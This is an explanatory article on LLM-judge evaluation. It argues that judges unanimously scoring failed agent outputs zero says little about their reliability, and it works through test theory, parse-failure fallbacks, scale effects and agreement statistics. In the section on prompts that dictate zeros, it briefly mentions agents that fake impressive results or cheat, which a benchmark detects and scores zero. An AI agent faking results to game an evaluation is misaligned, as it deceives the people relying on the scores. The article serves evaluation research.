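# Floor effects in LLM-judge scoring: why unanimous zeros on failed outputs do not show that judges are reliable

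## What do agreement, reliability and a floor effect mean when language models grade outputs?

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another AI system's output, usually against written criteria. Developers use LLM judges because expert human marking is slow and expensive, and because much AI output, such as essays, reports and research plans, has no single right answer that ordinary software could check. To find out whether the scores can be trusted, evaluators often have several judges score the same output and report how closely the scores match.

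An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Suppose a company asks one to write a market report, but it crashes and leaves an empty file. Three judges each give the file 0 out of 10, and the evaluator reports perfect agreement. The arithmetic is correct, because the scores match in all three pairs of judges.

When judges all give an empty file 0, their agreement is almost no evidence of how they would score a finished report with a sound argument and two wrong figures. An empty file contains nothing to assess, so a good judge and a poor one will both return 0. Yet people often infer from this agreement that the judges' scores are reliable.

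*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends that when three judges compare two answers, a unanimous verdict be treated as high-confidence, a 2–1 split as medium and a three-way split as low. This is sensible for a single verdict, and nobody disputes that the empty file should score 0. But confidence in one verdict does not show that the judges are reliable. The handbook has a separate test for that, in which evaluators compare a judge with human annotators on a representative sample of items. A crashed run is far from a representative sample.

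Raters can agree on clear cases and disagree sharply on hard ones, and this also happens well above the bottom of the scale. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) covers 29 raters of Thai bar exam essays, 26 of them language models and three of them human. On 12 uncontested answers, all 29 raters scored within the humans' range of 5.5 to 6.3. On the contested answers, one examiner gave marks between 1 and 2 while the other two gave marks between 6 and 8, and none of the 26 models reproduced the low marks. The scores on the 12 uncontested answers did not reveal this disagreement.

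### How a judge arrives at a score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as the logic that scores the result. An LLM judge is one kind of grader, and its prompt typically contains the task, the output and a rubric. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines a rubric in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) as a set of discrete scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. A rubric for the market report might reserve 9 and 10 for reports that give a source for every figure, and 0 for files with no usable content. The judge replies with a number, often with a short justification, and the evaluation software extracts the number.

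In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) call this pointwise scoring and contrast it with pairwise grading, where the judge picks the better of two responses. Unanimous zeros are a problem of pointwise scoring because a pairwise verdict has no lowest mark.

An evaluator can get more than one score for an output by asking several judges, preferably from different model families, or by running one judge several times. Repeated runs are useful because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same judge with the same prompt may return 6 and then 7. Anthropic lists this randomness as a weakness of model-based graders, along with the need to calibrate them against human graders.

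### Agreement, reliability, stability and validity

Researchers often use "agreement" and "reliability" loosely. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) reports that medical studies of how clinicians read fetal heart traces used the two terms interchangeably, although they call for different statistics.

Agreement is how close different judges' scores are for the same output. Reliability is the share of score variance that reflects differences between outputs rather than judge error. Vanbelle and colleagues describe it as an instrument's ability to tell objects apart within a particular population. Stability is whether a judge gives the same output the same score again, under the same prompt or a reworded one. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measures stability under the same prompt by running each judge three times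 with identical settings, and calls it self-reliability. Validity is whether the scores measure the quality they are meant to measure.

Some invented scores for four finished reports show how far these can come apart.

| Output | Judge A | Judge A, second run | Judge B | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Report 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Report 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Report 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

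Agreement between the two judges is poor because Judge B scores every report two points higher. But they put the reports in the same order with the same gaps, so their scores correlate perfectly. *How to assess and compare inter-rater reliability, agreement and correlation of ratings*, a paper on how parents and teachers rate children's vocabulary, treats the three properties in its title as separate questions for this reason.

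Whether the judges are also reliable depends on how the evaluator will use the marks. The constant two-point gap does not affect a ranking, so for that purpose reliability is perfect. With a pass mark of 7, however, Judge A passes one report and Judge B passes three, so the evaluator should count the gap as error.

Judge A is perfectly stable over two runs, but the expert prefers the two reports that both judges scored lowest. If the expert's marks capture what the company wants from a market report, neither judge's scores are valid, and re-running the judges would not reveal this.

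Real judges can also be stable without being valid. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that scored above 0.95 for repeating their own verdicts but strongly favoured answers based on their position in the prompt. They point out that, in the extreme case, a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first would repeat itself perfectly.

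Validity also depends on whose standard the evaluator wants to apply. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings. The scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Both panels' combined ratings were reliable, so noise in the crowdworkers' ratings does not explain the gap. The two groups were consistently rating different things, and an evaluator could not have used a reliability figure to decide which group to follow.

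### Why reliability needs outputs that differ

The formal definition comes from classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century for human examinations. It splits every score into two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average that an output would receive if the marking could be repeated endlessly. It need not be the score the output deserves. If a judge overrates every long report by two points, those two points are part of the true score and count against validity. Error is whatever changes from one marking to the next. Provided that error is unrelated to the true score, the variances of the two parts add up to the variance of the observed scores (variance being the average squared distance from the mean), and reliability is the true part's share:

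reliability = true-score variance / (true-score variance + error variance)

In the table above, the reports' average marks across the two judges are 4, 6, 7 and 9, with a variance of 4.33. The judges' averages are 5.5 and 7.5, with a variance of 2. Counting the two-point gap between the judges as error gives 4.33 / (4.33 + 2), or about 0.68, while ignoring it gives 1.

The numerator, the variance in true scores, depends on which outputs are graded. Suppose the judges' error variance is 1. On reports whose true scores have a variance of 4, their reliability is 0.8. On a batch of nearly equal reports, with a true-score variance of 0.25, it falls to 0.2, though the judges are exactly as accurate as before. On reports of identical quality it is 0, however small the error. An evaluator can find out whether a judge tells better work from worse only by showing it some of each. The empty file is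 a single output, so its true-score variance is zero.

Geoffrey Norman (2008), in *Discrimination and reliability*, illustrates this with a bathroom scale. He imagines stepping on an old scale ten times and reading 100 kilograms each time, then stepping on a digital one and getting ten different readings between 100.045 and 100.817. He was criticizing an index that would rate the first scale useless and the second excellent because the second scale's readings vary. All twenty readings are of the same man, so the variation is error, and neither set shows whether a scale can distinguish a heavier person from a lighter one. The ten identical readings are more like the three zeros, because a scale jammed at 100 would also have produced them.

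The error share can be large for real judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored responses to 29 questions over 50 trials. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3 percent of the variance in scores, and the judges' run-to-run noise accounted for the other 44.7 percent. The paper attributes the larger share to real differences in quality, which is somewhat generous because that share would also include any bias a judge repeats on every run, such as scoring long answers higher.

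The harder dispute is over how to interpret a reliability value. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) follow psychological testing and accept a reliability above 0.7, meaning that at least 70 percent of the variance reflects true quality. They treat a lower value as a sign that a model cannot serve as a judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) objects that the value also depends on the spread of the outputs that the judge happened to score.

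Zhu tested a coefficient that measures how consistently the items on a yes-or-no checklist rank a set of answers. In a simulation, Zhu fixed the judge's error rate at 4.72 percent of checklist marks and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. The coefficient rose from 0.01 when the answers were alike to 0.68 when they differed most. Zhu also had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark science answers written for the test, for which the correct marks were known. The coefficient was 0.5223 on the model's marks and 0.5231 on the correct ones, so a marker that never erred would have looked no better than the model. Zhu says this near-tie is partly luck, because the model's errors happened to cluster in a way that raised its coefficient. The simulation does not depend on that luck, and it is enough to support the objection that a cut-off of 0.7 means little unless the evaluator also reports how varied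 the outputs were.

### The floor and the ceiling

A floor is the lowest score a scale allows, here 0. A floor effect is the loss of information that occurs when many outputs receive that score, hiding any differences among them. The standard example comes from intelligence testing. If preschool children take a test meant for adults, many will score near the lowest result the test can report, which was an IQ of 40 on most adult tests in use around 2010. The children may differ greatly in ability, but a psychologist would need a test with easier questions to see this. Two psychologists who marked the adult tests would agree almost perfectly, but their agreement would not show that they are skilled at assessing four-year-olds.

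A floor effect lowers the variance of the recorded scores. If true scores follow a bell curve and the lowest fifth are all recorded as the floor value, the recorded variance is about 69 percent of the true variance.

A failed output is one that an independent check, separate from the judges' scores, marks as empty, crashed, cut off or otherwise unusable. A completed output passes that check and has content to grade, good or bad. Some failed outputs are partial failures, such as a report that breaks off after four competent pages. If that report and an empty file both get 0, the data no longer show a real difference in quality, as happened with the preschoolers. If ten empty files all get 0, no difference is lost, because the files do not differ in quality. An evaluator who has only the scores sees a row of zeros in both cases and cannot tell them apart.

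A ceiling effect is the opposite of a floor effect and occurs when many outputs receive the highest score. If half a class gets full marks on an easy exam, for example, the teacher can't use the scores to rank the best students. AI evaluators know the effect mostly from benchmarks that have become too easy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls such benchmarks saturated and tells evaluators of the most capable models to watch for them, since the results no longer distinguish between high-scoring models.

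## Why do judges all give a failed output the same zero?

The three zeros for the empty market report could have come about in four ways. The judges may have found nothing that earned marks, or they may have followed an instruction in their prompt to give an empty file 0. The evaluation software may have entered the zeros without calling a judge, or it may have entered them because it could not read the judges' replies. The scores are identical in all four cases, so an evaluator has to read the prompt and the scoring code to find out whether the judges assessed the report.

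### No content to reward

The simplest case is a rubric that gives marks for what an output contains. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the share of criteria met, on a scale from 0 to 10, so an answer that meets three of five criteria gets 6. A blank answer meets none, so any judge that can recognise that it is blank will give it 0.

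The judge decides only that the content is missing. With AI agents, a judge can get even this wrong and give a failed run a positive score, because the run may leave a long record of plans and attempted steps that looks like work. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, used a second model to audit positive scores that met certain warning criteria. The second model found 143 scores that the evidence did not support, and the benchmark reset them to zero. In the most common pattern, the agent was stuck in a loop, and in some other cases it had run out of time. Agreement measured after the reset would include zeros that the first judge never gave.

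The wording of the criteria also matters, because a blank page fails "includes a summary" but passes "contains no bullet points". *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow formatting instructions, and some of its criteria forbid a feature. An empty response would pass all of these if judges went by the wording alone.

### A prompt that dictates the zero

Gao and colleagues prevent this with a rule in the judges' prompt. Each response has three formatting requirements, worth one point each. The judge must give 0 for all three if the response is empty, contains only spaces, punctuation, garbled text or meaningless characters, or gives no final answer that can be assessed. Both judges, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, receive the same prompt.

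When both judges give a blank response 0, they are following the same instruction. They have to recognise that the response is blank, and for garbled text they may have to consider whether any of it makes sense. But they do not assess the formatting, so their agreement is no evidence that they would agree on whether a line of bold text counts as a heading.

The prompt also requires a judge to give 0 when it cannot assess a requirement, for example because information is missing or the requirements conflict. A shared 0 can therefore mean that the response broke the requirement or that neither judge could assess it. The difference is easy to miss because humans in the main evaluation review only a sample of the cases where the judges disagree, so a score the judges agree on stands.

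Prompts can also push weak outputs to the floor less directly. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) uses several language models to score German students' written answers, and its prompt tells them to take the stricter reading in borderline cases. On a numeric scale, they must choose the lower level unless the answer clearly meets the higher one. This rule is a reasonable way to keep judges from scoring too generously, but it also means that judges who are unsure about the same weak answer will tend to give it the same low mark, so some of their agreement will come from the rule.

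*WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, instructs its judge to put runs that "tried hard but produced nothing usable" at the bottom of the rubric. If the judge finds evidence of cheating and can quote it, the final score is also zero. An agent that faked an impressive result and an agent that produced nothing can therefore both score zero. Both scores are defensible as policy, since neither agent did the job, but detecting cheating is a very different test of a judge from merely noticing that a file is missing.

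### Zeros that no judge gave

Many evaluations handle empty files in software because sending them to a language model costs money and achieves little. *ChartAct* (2026) tests whether agents can answer questions about interactive charts on web pages, and uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge the answers. If an answer is missing or empty, the software assigns 0.0 without calling the model. The model judges any other answer three times, and the answer counts as correct if at least two votes are positive.

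This does no harm as long as the missing answer has a single final score. But an evaluator who wants to measure how consistently the model votes might build a table with a column for each of the three votes. If the evaluator fills the row for a missing answer with three zeros, the table shows perfect agreement even though the model never voted on that answer.

One response can receive both kinds of mark. Some problems in *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level combinatorics, ask for both a proof and an explicit construction that a program can verify. If the construction is missing or malformed, it gets 0 and the verifier does not run. A language model still marks the proof if the software can extract it. An evaluator could learn about judges from the marks for these proofs but not from the zeros for the constructions.

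*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) makes a similar distinction for tests that show a judge two identical texts. Identical passages of ordinary text test the judge, whereas empty inputs test how the surrounding software handles an unusual case. The paper warns that combining the two can make a software fault look like a general weakness of the judge. Conversely, software that handles empty files correctly can make the judges look good.

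### Replies that the software cannot read

A parse failure occurs when the evaluation software cannot extract the answer or score it needs from a reply. The reply may come from the judge or from the system under test.

Suppose the agent's market report deserves a 7, but the service that runs the judges is down or the judges reply in the wrong format. The recorded score then depends on how the evaluation code handles the error. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) labels such a case "unknown" and converts it to a score of 0.0. *BLUEX v2* also gives evaluation errors a value of 0. *R³-Bench* (2026), in which models solve six problems on one shared budget, gives no credit when a judge or verifier fails, but it records the failure. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, marks the item as skipped and leaves it out of the score.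 *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system that generates test environments for agents, enters a neutral 0.5 when the call to the judge fails.

If one outage hit all three judges of the market report, the record could show three zeros for a good report that no judge had scored. The rule in *ClawEnvKit* would instead produce three scores of 0.5, which would agree just as perfectly. In both cases the scores match because the software entered the same constant three times.

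The effect may be small in practice. In the safety stress test, the results were the same whether the unknown cases were counted as failures, counted as passes or left out. But parse failures in the tested system's answers can change results a great deal, and the best measurement of this comes from multiple-choice benchmarks.

Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, examined the official scoring code of eight benchmarks for vision-language models. Each benchmark needs a fallback rule for answers that do not clearly name an option. In MMAD, a benchmark for industrial inspection, a model was asked whether a part was defective, with the options "Yes" and "No", and replied "The object is a nail." MMAD's scorer picks the option whose spelling is closest to the reply. Here it picked "Yes" and marked the answer correct. A stricter scorer would have marked it wrong, and a human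 reader would say that the model had not answered.

To measure the effect, Hasan and Lwowski scored the same stored responses from five open models several times, changing only the fallback for unreadable answers. On MMAD's 1,670 questions, Pixtral 12B scored 65.6 percent with the official fallback and 44.4 percent when unreadable answers counted as wrong. Llama 3.2 11B's score fell from 74.1 to 52.2 percent with the same change. These two models failed to name an option letter on 29 and 37 percent of the questions, respectively. The other three models gave readable option letters, and their scores did not change.

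The table gives the largest change for any of the five models on each benchmark, compared with counting unreadable answers as wrong.

| Benchmark | What the official scorer does with an unreadable answer | Largest change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMAD | Picks the option with the closest spelling | 22.0 |
| PMC-VQA | Picks the option with the closest spelling | 9.7 |
| OmniMedVQA | Picks the option with the closest spelling | 8.3 |
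| MMMU | Picks an option at random | 8.7 |
| ScienceQA | Picks an option at random | 30.3 |
| POPE | Answers "yes" | 2.5 |
| MathVista | Has a language model extract the answer, then picks the closest option | 1.7 |
| MathVision | Marks the answer wrong | 0 |

Hasan and Lwowski give 22 points as their main result and treat ScienceQA separately, because most of its parse failures are format mismatches. Its scorer accepts only the form "The answer is X." and the models mostly wrote "The answer is (X)." Llama gave 507 answers that the scorer could not read, and 460 of them had the letter in brackets. Llama's official score was 44.8 percent, and it rose to 74.3 percent when the scorer accepted both forms.

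The ScienceQA figures also show that a zero can be misleading. Without the random guesses, which contributed 30.3 points, Llama's official score would have been about 14.5 percent. The gap between 14.5 and 74.3 percent consists of correct answers that a strict scorer would have marked 0 because of a pair of brackets. Ten strict scorers running the same code would have agreed on all of those zeros.

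Counting unreadable answers as wrong therefore also introduces errors, because some of them are right. Human annotators read 110 of the unreadable MMAD answers without seeing the correct option, and found that the model had given the right answer in words, such as "No", in 17 percent. The official fallback makes far more errors in the other direction. It marked 72 percent of the 110 as correct, although the model had chosen an option in only 23 percent.

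The five models are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Stronger models name an option more dependably, which removes the need for a fallback, but their answers can still be misread. A newer reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, had no parse failures on MMAD, but it repeated the list of options before answering. It scored 78.4 percent with versions of MMAD's code that take the last letter in the response and 68.9 percent with versions that take the first. Changing only the fallback did not reliably change which models scored higher than others, so it mainly distorts the scores themselves.

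### Empty outputs and partial failures

Even when judges read a failed output and correctly give it a 0, the meaning of their agreement depends on what the output contained. Agreement on empty files is trivial because they contain nothing to rank.

Judges can disagree about the quality of partial failures without the scores showing it. Suppose one failed market report is only a list of headings and another breaks off after four competent pages. The rubric reserves 0 for anything the company could not use, so both judges give both reports 0. If the scale had continued below 0, the judges might have scored the reports as follows.

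| Failed report | Judge A's mark on the longer scale | Judge B's mark on the longer scale | Mark that both judges report |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of headings | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Four pages, then nothing | −1 | −3 | 0 |

The judges differ by two points on each report. Judge A ranks the four pages higher, while Judge B ranks the outline higher, perhaps because it is complete and the four pages are not. A company using these rankings to find out which agent was closer to working would get contradictory answers. But all four recorded scores are zero, so they show perfect agreement, and no statistic computed from them can reveal the disagreement.

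Negative marks only stand for differences that the scale has no room to record. The same issue comes up with human raters. In *The Biological Basis of Mathematical Beauty*, people rated equations from −5 to 5, and the paper acknowledges that some equations rated −5 might have received a lower rating on a scale from −10 to 10. To test whether this could affect the conclusions, the researchers ran simulations that subtracted random amounts from the −5 ratings. Such simulations can show how much a conclusion depends on the missing values, but they cannot recover the ratings people would have given on a wider scale.

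Zeros in AI evaluations do hide differences of this kind. In *R³-Bench*, a model gets no credit for a problem that it never attempts or abandons halfway. The researchers looked at problems that agents missed but could have solved within the budget. When the budget was very tight, GPT-5.5 had used it on other problems in 66 percent of these cases. With a looser budget, the most common cause, at 55 percent, was that the model had made some progress and then stopped. A developer would want to fix these two faults in different ways, but couldn't tell them apart from the score alone.

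The benchmark's accuracy figures also create a floor for answers that are nearly right. Some of its automatic scorers can give partial credit, but the main tables count only full credit as correct, so an answer that earned 0.9 has the same score as no answer. This convention is sensible for measuring how many problems a model solves, but it removes most of the information needed to compare the unsolved ones.

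### Why scores near the floor must be close together

A mathematical limit makes agreement near the floor unavoidable. If all scores lie between a lowest mark a and a highest mark b, and their mean is m, then

variance ≤ (m − a)(b − m)

On a scale from 0 to 10, scores with mean m have a variance of at most m(10 − m). Each score x is between 0 and 10, so x² is at most 10x, and the mean of the squared scores is at most 10m. The variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so it is at most 10m − m², or m(10 − m).

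The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures spread in the same units as the scores. With a mean of 5, it can be as large as 5, which happens when half the scores are 0 and half are 10. With a mean of 0.1, it can be at most about 1, which happens when 99 of 100 scores are 0 and the other is 10. With a mean of 0, it must be 0 because every score is 0.

The limit applies to several judges' scores for one output as well as to scores across many outputs. Three judges whose average for a report is 5 could have given it 0, 5 and 10. If their average is 0.1, their scores add up to 0.3, so no two of them can differ by more than 0.3. If their average is 0, they must all have given 0. Once an evaluator has reported that a panel's average for an output is 0, adding that the judges agreed perfectly therefore gives no new information.

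The same limit applies when people do the rating. *Under my umbrella*, a paper on the statistics of rating scales, notes that ratings can vary most when their mean is in the middle of the scale.

The limit applies to the recorded scores, so outputs with low scores can still differ in quality. The two failed market reports have a recorded variance of 0 however much they differ.

### Choosing outputs because every judge gave them 0

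The agreement becomes circular if an evaluator uses the zeros to decide which outputs count as failures. Suppose three judges ignore the outputs and each independently pick a whole number from 0 to 10 at random. The chance that all three pick 0 is 1 in 11 × 11 × 11, or 1 in 1,331, so the evaluator can expect about ten unanimous zeros over 13,310 outputs. If the evaluator then labels those ten "the failed outputs" and measures agreement on them, the judges will agree perfectly even though their scores are random.

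Better judges would get the same result, because the group excludes every output on which the judges disagreed, including any failed output to which one judge gave a 2.

An independent check for failed outputs avoids the circularity. If software identifies ten empty files before any judge sees them, the judges can still disagree about the scores, and the unsupported credit in *OmniStepBench* shows that a judge can reward a failed run. Unanimous zeros on all ten files would then be evidence about the judges, but only about their ability to recognise an empty file.

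### How the choice of scale moves the floor

The lowest mark doesn't have to be 0 for this to happen. On a scale from 1 to 10, three judges would all give the empty market report a 1, and their agreement would be equally weak evidence that they are reliable. A scale that starts at 1 does make it easier to identify zeros added by software, since judges who keep to the scale never give a 0. On a scale from −5 to 5, software that replaces unreadable replies with 0 gives them a mark in the middle of the range, where these failures are easy to miss.

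Judges are also more likely to give the same zero when few marks are available. If they may use only whole numbers from 0 to 5, an output that deserves 0.4 will probably get 0, whereas on a scale from 0 to 100 it could get 8. *ClawEnvKit* allows its judge six values, and the lowest two are 0.0 for complete failure and 0.3 for minimal effort. Outputs that deserve 0.05 and 0.12 would both get 0 if the judge rounded to the nearest value. *ReFormBench* scores each requirement as 0 or 1 with no partial credit, so a response that follows most of a requirement gets the same mark for it as a response that follows none of it.

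Two experiments have tested how the choice of scale affects LLM judges more generally. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Six LLM judges and twelve graduate students scored 150 items from six benchmarks on all three scales. The researchers used an intraclass correlation (ICC) to measure how closely the two groups' average scores matched. The ICC is a reliability coefficient for numeric scores, and an ICC of 1 is perfect.

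| Scale | ICC among the humans | ICC among the LLM judges | ICC between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

The LLM judges agreed with each other most on the 0–10 scale and with the humans least on that same scale. The differences are modest, and the best scale varied by benchmark, so the table is weak evidence for always using 0–5. But an evaluator who chose the scale with the highest agreement among the judges would have chosen the wrong one for matching human opinion.

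Li and colleagues also checked whether each judge gave the same items equivalent scores on the three scales. If judges simply rescaled a fixed opinion, the ICC across scales would be close to 1. It averaged 0.958 on a benchmark of moral choices but 0.740 on the open-ended questions of MT-Bench. So for open-ended work, changing the scale changes the judgement itself to some extent. All three scales started at 0 and allowed fractions, so the experiment did not test scales that start at 1 or offer only a few marks.

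In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen scoring scales, some deliberately strange, such as 0.74 to 1.48. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions from six benchmarks and then scored its own answers on every scale. The researchers converted all the scores to a 0–100 range and compared them with those from the 0–5 scale. On average over the other twelve scales, 14.2 percent of the scores differed by more than 10 points and 5.7 percent by more than 20, although the answers, criteria and judge were the same.

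One reason is that judges favour certain numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 in 58.5 percent of cases. It seems to have treated 7 as the natural top mark, although 7.0 on that scale converts to only 80 out of 100. As a result, 81.5 percent of its scores differed by more than 10 points from those it gave on a plain 0–100 scale. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer cut the share of such differences from 64.8 to 3.2 percent on mathematics problems, but only from 97.1 to 71.6 percent on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests.

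These results mostly concern the top of the scale, because GPT-5-mini gave most answers high marks. Neither experiment tested failed outputs separately. But a preference for round numbers could well contribute to unanimous zeros, since 0 is both a round number and the lowest mark on most scales. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, one judge might give an empty file 6.2 and another 6.5, even though both would call it worthless. Judges may also differ in how readily they give 0 to outputs that did not fail.

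Unusual scales affect some judges much more than others. When Kim and colleagues switched from the 0–5 scale to the 0.74–1.48 scale, 12.7 percent of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1 percent for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. These two judges could agree closely on one scale and poorly on the other when scoring the same outputs.

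## What do agreement statistics report when every score is zero?

Suppose two judges score 100 empty market reports on a scale from 0 to 10 and give every one a 0. An evaluator can summarise their agreement with any of dozens of statistics. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) cites a review that compared 43 of them for unordered categories alone. With these scores, some statistics equal 1, which normally means perfect agreement. Others are undefined because their formulas reduce to zero divided by zero. The difference comes only from the evaluator's choice of statistic, since the scores are the same.

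### Formulas that come to 0/0

Percent agreement is the share of outputs to which both judges give the same score. Here it is 100 percent.

Its weakness is that judges who ignore the outputs will still match some of the time. Two judges who toss coins to pass or fail each report will agree on about half of them. Chance-corrected coefficients are meant to remove this kind of agreement, and the best known is Cohen's kappa:

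kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed proportion of matches and Pe is the proportion expected by chance. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) explain in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* that the numerator, Po − Pe, is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator, 1 − Pe, is the agreement beyond chance that raters would reach if they agreed perfectly. For the coin-tossers, Po and Pe are both about 0.5, so kappa is about 0.

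The evaluator calculates Pe from how often each judge uses each score. If Judge A gives 0 to 60 percent of outputs and Judge B gives 0 to 50 percent, they would both give 0 to the same output 30 percent of the time if their scores were unrelated. Pe is the sum of these products across all scores. In the all-zero set, both judges give 0 to every output, so Pe is 1 × 1 = 1, and kappa is (1 − 1) / (1 − 1), or 0/0.

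Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more judges. Po is now the share of judge pairs that agree on an output, averaged over all outputs. To get Pe, the evaluator pools all the scores, squares the proportion at each mark and adds the squares. If every score is 0, Po and Pe both equal 1, so kappa is again 0/0, however many judges there are.

Pearson's correlation divides the covariance of the two judges' scores by the product of their standard deviations. If a judge always gives 0, its standard deviation and the covariance are both 0, so the correlation is 0/0 too.

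The simplest intraclass correlation for two judges is

ICC = (between − within) / (between + within)

"Between" measures how much the outputs' average scores differ from one another, and "within" measures how much the judges' scores for the same output differ. Both are 0 when every score is zero. The reliability ratio, true-score variance divided by total variance, is 0/0 because the scores do not vary.

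### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher, developed a coefficient that works with any number of judges, with missing scores and with several kinds of scale:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between two scores for the same output, and De is the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole set. For numeric scores, disagreement is the squared difference.

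When every score is the same, as in the all-zero case, Do and De are both 0, so alpha, which is 1 − Do/De, is undefined. This is easy to get wrong. The developer of a free online calculator at first reasoned that alpha was 1, because Do is 0 and 0 divided by anything seems to be 0. A colleague pointed out the mistake in 2009, and the developer changed the calculator to report that alpha is undefined.

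No value on the scale fits the all-zero set, because the set meets the descriptions of both fixed points, 1 and 0. Hayes and Krippendorff use 1 for perfect agreement, and in discussing percent agreement they call 100 percent "an unambiguous indicator of reliability". They use 0 for scores that have no statistical relationship to the outputs. The judges agree perfectly, but their scores are unrelated to the outputs because every output has the same score.

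### Formulas that return 1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 as a replacement for kappa. It has the same form, (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), but a different term for chance:

Pe = [sum of p(1 − p) over all marks] / (K − 1)

Here p is the share of all scores that fall on a given mark and K is the number of marks on the scale. In the all-zero set, p is 1 for the mark 0 and 0 for every other mark, so each product p(1 − p) is 0. Pe is therefore 0 and AC1 is (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1.

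This works only if K includes marks that nobody used, so K is 11 on a scale from 0 to 10. A program that counted only the marks in the data would set K = 1 and divide by zero.

Bennett's S assumes that judges pick each of the K possible marks with equal probability, so they match by chance with probability 1/K. For the all-zero set, K = 11 and S = (1 − 1/11) / (1 − 1/11) = 1. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) recommend the B-statistic in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. It is the sum of the squared number of matches on each mark, divided by the sum of the products of the judges' totals for each mark. For the all-zero set, B = 100² / (100 × 100) = 1.

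Organisational psychologists often use a within-group index called r_wg, calculated separately for each thing rated. They divide the variance of the judges' scores by the variance expected if the judges used every mark equally often, then subtract the result from 1. With K marks, the expected variance is (K² − 1) / 12, or 10 on this scale. Each empty report has an r_wg of 1 − 0/10 = 1.

The coefficients that come to 0/0 all measure agreement relative to the spread of the recorded scores, which is zero when every score is zero. S and r_wg instead use a baseline set by the scale, which doesn't depend on the scores the judges give. AC1 does use the recorded scores, but its correction for chance agreement shrinks as they concentrate on one value and is zero when they are all the same.

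### One dissent from each judge

Now suppose Judge A gives a 1 to one report and Judge B gives a 1 to a different report. All their other scores are still 0, so they match on 98 of the 100 reports. Each judge scores 99 percent of the reports as 0 and 1 percent as 1.

For kappa:

Pe = 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802

kappa = (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = −0.0002 / 0.0198 ≈ −0.01

For AC1, counting only the two marks in use, so that K − 1 is 1:

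Pe = 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198

AC1 = (0.98 − 0.0198) / (1 − 0.0198) = 0.9602 / 0.9802 ≈ 0.98

AC1 still rounds to 0.98 if K is 11. The table gives the other coefficients for the same two sets of scores.

| Statistic | Both judges give 0 to all 100 reports | Each judge gives a 1 to a different report |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 100% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0/0 | −0.01 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0/0 | −0.01 |
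| Pearson's correlation | 0/0 | −0.01 |
| ICC | 0/0 | −0.005 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0/0 | −0.005 |
| Bennett's S (two marks) | 1 | 0.96 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Bangdiwala's B | 1 | 0.98 |
| r_wg (average over the reports) | 1 | 0.999 |

Kappa depends heavily on where the nonzero scores fall. If both judges had given their 1 to the same report, kappa would have been 1 instead of −0.01. If only Judge B had given a 1, kappa would have been 0. These three sets differ from the all-zero set by only one or two scores out of 200, but their kappas vary so much that no value is a natural replacement for 0/0.

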